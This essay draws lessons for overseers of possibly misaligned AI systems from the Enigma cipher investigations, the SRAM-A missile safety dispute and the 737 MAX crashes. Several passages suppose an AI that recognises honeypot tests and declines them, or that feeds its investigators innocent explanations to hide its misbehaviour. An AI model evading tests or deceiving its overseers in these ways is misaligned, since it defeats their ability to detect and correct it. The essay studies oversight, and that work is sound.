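German submarines in the Atlantic hunted in groups, which their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, directed by radio. The navy enciphered the messages on the Enigma machine, whose rotors changed the letter substitution with every key press. If Dönitz had stopped using Enigma, he would have had to give up the radio control his tactics relied on, or wait for another machine while Britain brought in more convoys.

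By the summer of 1941 British codebreakers were reading much of this traffic, with the help of captured documents. That June the Royal Navy caught most of the tankers and supply ships that Germany had sent to support the battleship Bismarck. In late September a British submarine turned up in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where several U-boats had arranged to meet. Dönitz thought this was unlikely to be an accident, and wrote in his war diary that either the enemy had compromised the cipher or someone had leaked the plan.

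The navy's communications service, which was responsible for the cipher, investigated. Its chief, Rear Admiral Erhard Maertens, reported in October that the cipher did not appear to be broken. The British would have needed both a machine and the current settings to read the messages, and each suspicious event could have had another cause, such as a sighting, direction-finding or a spy.

This method is flawed because several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose each incident is twice as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher as if it isn't, and the incidents are otherwise unrelated. An investigator who starts with a 5% estimate that the cipher is broken should raise it to 63% after five incidents. One who finds an innocent explanation for each incident and then forgets the incident will still be at 5%.

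The navy did strengthen the machine. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of possible settings by 26. The British could not read their messages for most of the next ten months. This partial remedy helped Germany a great deal, even though the navy had officially cleared the old machine.

It failed because the navy had kept the new machine compatible with the old one. The fourth rotor did not turn while the operator typed, and in one position the machine behaved exactly like a three-rotor Enigma. U-boats used that position for weather reports so that shore stations with older machines could read them. On 30 October 1942 British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 and recovered its weather codebook. Two of them drowned when the submarine went down. From December the codebreakers could use the weather reports to work out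 the settings of three rotors. They then needed at most 26 attempts to find the position of the fourth.

Dönitz became suspicious again in early 1943. The Germans were reading a British convoy cipher at the time, so they could see how much the British knew about U-boat positions. Naval investigators compared this knowledge with what the British could have learned without breaking Enigma. By March Dönitz had accepted that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, airborne radar was the main explanation. Radar was helping the Allies sink many U-boats, which made the wrong conclusion more believable. In August a source in Switzerland warned German intelligence that the Allies were reading the navy's orders to U-boats. The navy reviewed the cipher again, tightened its procedures and kept using Enigma until the end of the war.

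The historian R. A. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), attributes much of this failure to German confidence in the machine's theoretical strength and to the lack of a central body that could have challenged it. The investigators had calculated how long it would take to try every setting, but the British had found ways to avoid trying them all. The investigators could have run a more useful check by announcing a false meeting only in Enigma messages and seeing whether British ships arrived. Overseers can test an AI system similarly by giving it an opportunity that only a misaligned system would take, though a system that recognises the trap can decline it.

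About three quarters of the men who served in U-boats died. Codebreaking was only one reason, along with radar, aircraft and better escorts. The British kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s, so for decades the officers who had judged the Enigma machine secure continued to believe they had been right.

### The SRAM-A missile, 1974–90

During the Cold War the United States kept bombers on alert with nuclear weapons loaded, so that they could take off before Soviet missiles hit their bases. From 1972 many of them carried the SRAM-A, a short-range missile with a nuclear warhead. Its overseers worried about what a fire or crash might do to the missile, not that anyone would misuse it.

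In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, sent a written warning to the Atomic Energy Commission. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints his letter. He explained that engineers had designed most air-delivered weapons for long storage in bunkers and occasional transport, before the military began keeping so many of them on alert. In an accident, charred plastic or melted solder could let current bypass a safety device, and stray electricity could switch the device itself. He recommended retiring several weapons or refitting them with two independent safety devices. These weapons included the SRAM warhead, which was less than three years old.

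Sandia already had a remedy, a design meant to make accidental nuclear explosions much less likely. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls leading its development. The design uses two "strong links", which keep electricity away from the detonators unless each receives a particular signal, and a "weak link", which a fire destroys before the strong links can fail, so a burning weapon should disable itself. The first bomb with this system entered the stockpile in 1977.

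Refitting the older weapons was much harder to arrange. When Fowler and his colleague Bob Peurifoy first raised the problem, some of Sandia's managers objected that a refit would imply the laboratory had made mistakes. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually, and preferred to spend the money on research. The military worried more about a weapon failing in a war than about one going off in an accident. Official policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which allowed operational requirements to determine how much safety was possible.

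In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. An expert told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

Two official reviews in the 1980s agreed with the engineers. In 1985 a presidential group found it "distressing" that the government had known in 1973 how to improve the stockpile's safety but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988 a panel chaired by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, concluded that the potential for an accident would stay unacceptably high until the known problems were fixed. By the end of the decade the Defense Department had taken older B28 bombs off alert unless they had been refitted, but the SRAM-A stayed on alert because officials were waiting for its successor, SRAM II,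 which was still years away.

On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified to the Senate. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that their testimony undercut Energy Department officials' claim that all the weapons were safe. The directors unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers, which appeared to surprise the Energy and Defense departments, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off alert in June. According to a tribute to Peurifoy published by Nukewatch (2019), the effort behind that order included briefings to more than 5,000 people, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé.

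In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to Congress in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. They were concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for many years after officials learned of them. One reason was that the armed service that used a weapon also chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. Drell's panel recommended independent "red teams" that would look for faults and could take disagreements to the secretaries of defence and energy. It said that resolving a dispute should require proof that the weapon was safe, not just a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

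They accepted that a safer warhead has to be heavier or less powerful. Warheads can use an explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, but it has only about two thirds as much energy per pound.

None of these weapons ever had an accidental nuclear explosion. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress from the same period, Ray Kidder called their nuclear safety record perfect. That record is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it might seem. If the SRAM-A had carried a 5% risk of an accidental nuclear explosion every year, which is far higher than anyone claimed, it would still have had a 44% chance of getting through sixteen years without one. Since 1968, the official standard had been a chance of no more than one in a million of a nuclear explosion in each accident. No realistic number of fires and crashes could show whether a weapon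 met that standard, so the engineers had to rely on burning and crushing components in the laboratory.

The United States gave up little by following Cheney's order. The missiles came off the alert bombers but stayed in the arsenal, and the Berlin Wall had already fallen. In September 1991 President Bush took the remaining bombers off alert and cancelled SRAM II. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retirements largely resolved the Drell panel's concerns. The Sandia managers had been partly right that old weapons would be retired, but the SRAM-A had stayed on alert for sixteen years after Fowler's warning, pending a replacement that never entered service.

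The government kept this distrusted weapon in place while the rivalry was intense and removed it when the rivalry was almost over, so the case gives little reason to expect an overseer to withdraw an AI system while a rival is a month or two behind.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, agreed in July 2011 to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided instead to develop the 737 MAX by putting new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s.

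The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. The company did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to present the aircraft as nearly the same as the old one.

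On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. The order did not mention MCAS by name.

In an analysis of 3 December, the FAA then estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and be in use for 45 years, which meant a crash about every three years. The FAA decided to let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and expected the instructions to pilots to control the risk in the meantime.

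On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A bad sensor reading had set off MCAS again. The pilots switched off the electric controls for the tail, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March and did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

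The public learned of the FAA's estimate in December 2019, when a House committee released it at a hearing. A rate of 15 crashes in 45 years means a low risk over a few months, even though it sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate implies one crash for about every 9,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 350 were in service between the analysis and 10 March, so the chance of another crash in that period would have been about 1%.

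Either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was far too low, and it had good reason to suspect the second. All the MAX aircraft had together flown for fewer than 200 years when the first one crashed. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was only about 2%. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The first crash should have cast more doubt on that assumption than on any other. An oversight body that estimates the danger from an AI system could make the same mistake if its estimate depends on a safeguard that has just failed.

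Competition with Airbus influenced the design of the MAX more than the decision to keep it flying. In its final report of September 2020, the House committee found that the pressure to compete had led Boeing to try hard to cut costs and stay on schedule. The FAA, which let the plane keep flying, had no market share to protect. Its officials trusted the pilots, expected a fix soon, and relied heavily on information from Boeing. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

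Grounding the MAX after the first crash would have interrupted deliveries and might have sent some customers to Airbus. Boeing kept it flying, and by January 2020 the company estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. The fear of falling behind Airbus therefore led to a much larger loss, although nobody at Boeing could have known that in November 2018.

### The cases compared

| | Hydrogen bomb | Enigma | SRAM-A | 737 MAX |
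|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | President Truman | German naval command, on its communications service's advice | Air Force and Defense Department; in the end, Cheney | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing |
| Reason for distrust | Unlimited power; mass killing of civilians | The enemy kept turning up in the right place | Tests showed that fire could defeat the safety devices | One crash, then an estimate of 15 more |
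| What the rival threatened | A Soviet hydrogen bomb | British convoys getting through | A surprise Soviet attack | Airbus winning customers |
| Decision | Build it | Keep it, with a fourth rotor on Atlantic U-boats | Keep it on alert until June 1990 | Keep flying, with instructions to pilots |
| Learned later | The United States could probably have waited | The British had been reading it | The engineers were right about the fault; no warhead exploded | The instructions were not enough |

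The overseers of Enigma and the 737 MAX responded to the warnings with something between carrying on and stopping, much like the restricted use or quick fixes available to an AI developer. Both remedies were quick and kept the system in service, but neither fixed the underlying weakness. Enigma's fourth rotor gave the navy ten months, which could have been enough time to introduce a different machine if the navy had believed it needed one. The FAA did use its extra time to have a repair developed, but the second crash came before it was ready.

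The people who ran a system were also poor judges of it. The naval communications service investigated its own cipher, the Air Force chaired the safety reviews of its own missile, and the FAA learned about MCAS from the company selling it. Today's oversight bodies similarly depend on AI developers for information. But independence did not ensure that advice was followed. Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee, which had no stake in the hydrogen bomb and gave clear advice.

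Doing without a system was easier when an older one could take over. The United States had atomic bombs in 1950 and other nuclear weapons for its bombers in 1990, and many airlines still flew earlier versions of the 737. The German navy had no comparable replacement for Enigma and never stopped using it.

People remember these cases because of how they ended, which makes stopping look wiser than it may usually be. In January 2013 the FAA grounded another new Boeing airliner, the 787, after batteries overheated on two aircraft without killing anyone. It let the 787 fly again about three months later with a redesigned battery system. Few people outside aviation remember this, and nobody can say whether the grounding prevented a crash. Organisations must also have kept using many doubtful machines without harm. A fair estimate of how often overseers are right to continue would have to include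 those cases.

The four cases also differ from a distrusted AI system in what people doubted, and none of the four technologies had aims of its own. The SRAM-A and the 737 MAX had suspected technical faults, which engineers could reproduce on a test bench or in a simulator. Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, not whether to keep relying on it. Enigma is closer to the AI case, because its users had to infer from scattered events whether the machine was helping the enemy.

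None of these technologies could deceive the people in charge of it, though other people sometimes did. Boeing's employees misled the FAA, and the British hid from the Germans that they had broken their cipher. Before attacking an enemy convoy in the Mediterranean, the British would often send an aircraft to fly over it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. German investigators then had a ready explanation that did not involve the cipher. A capable misaligned system could supply such explanations itself, and it would know what its investigators were looking for.
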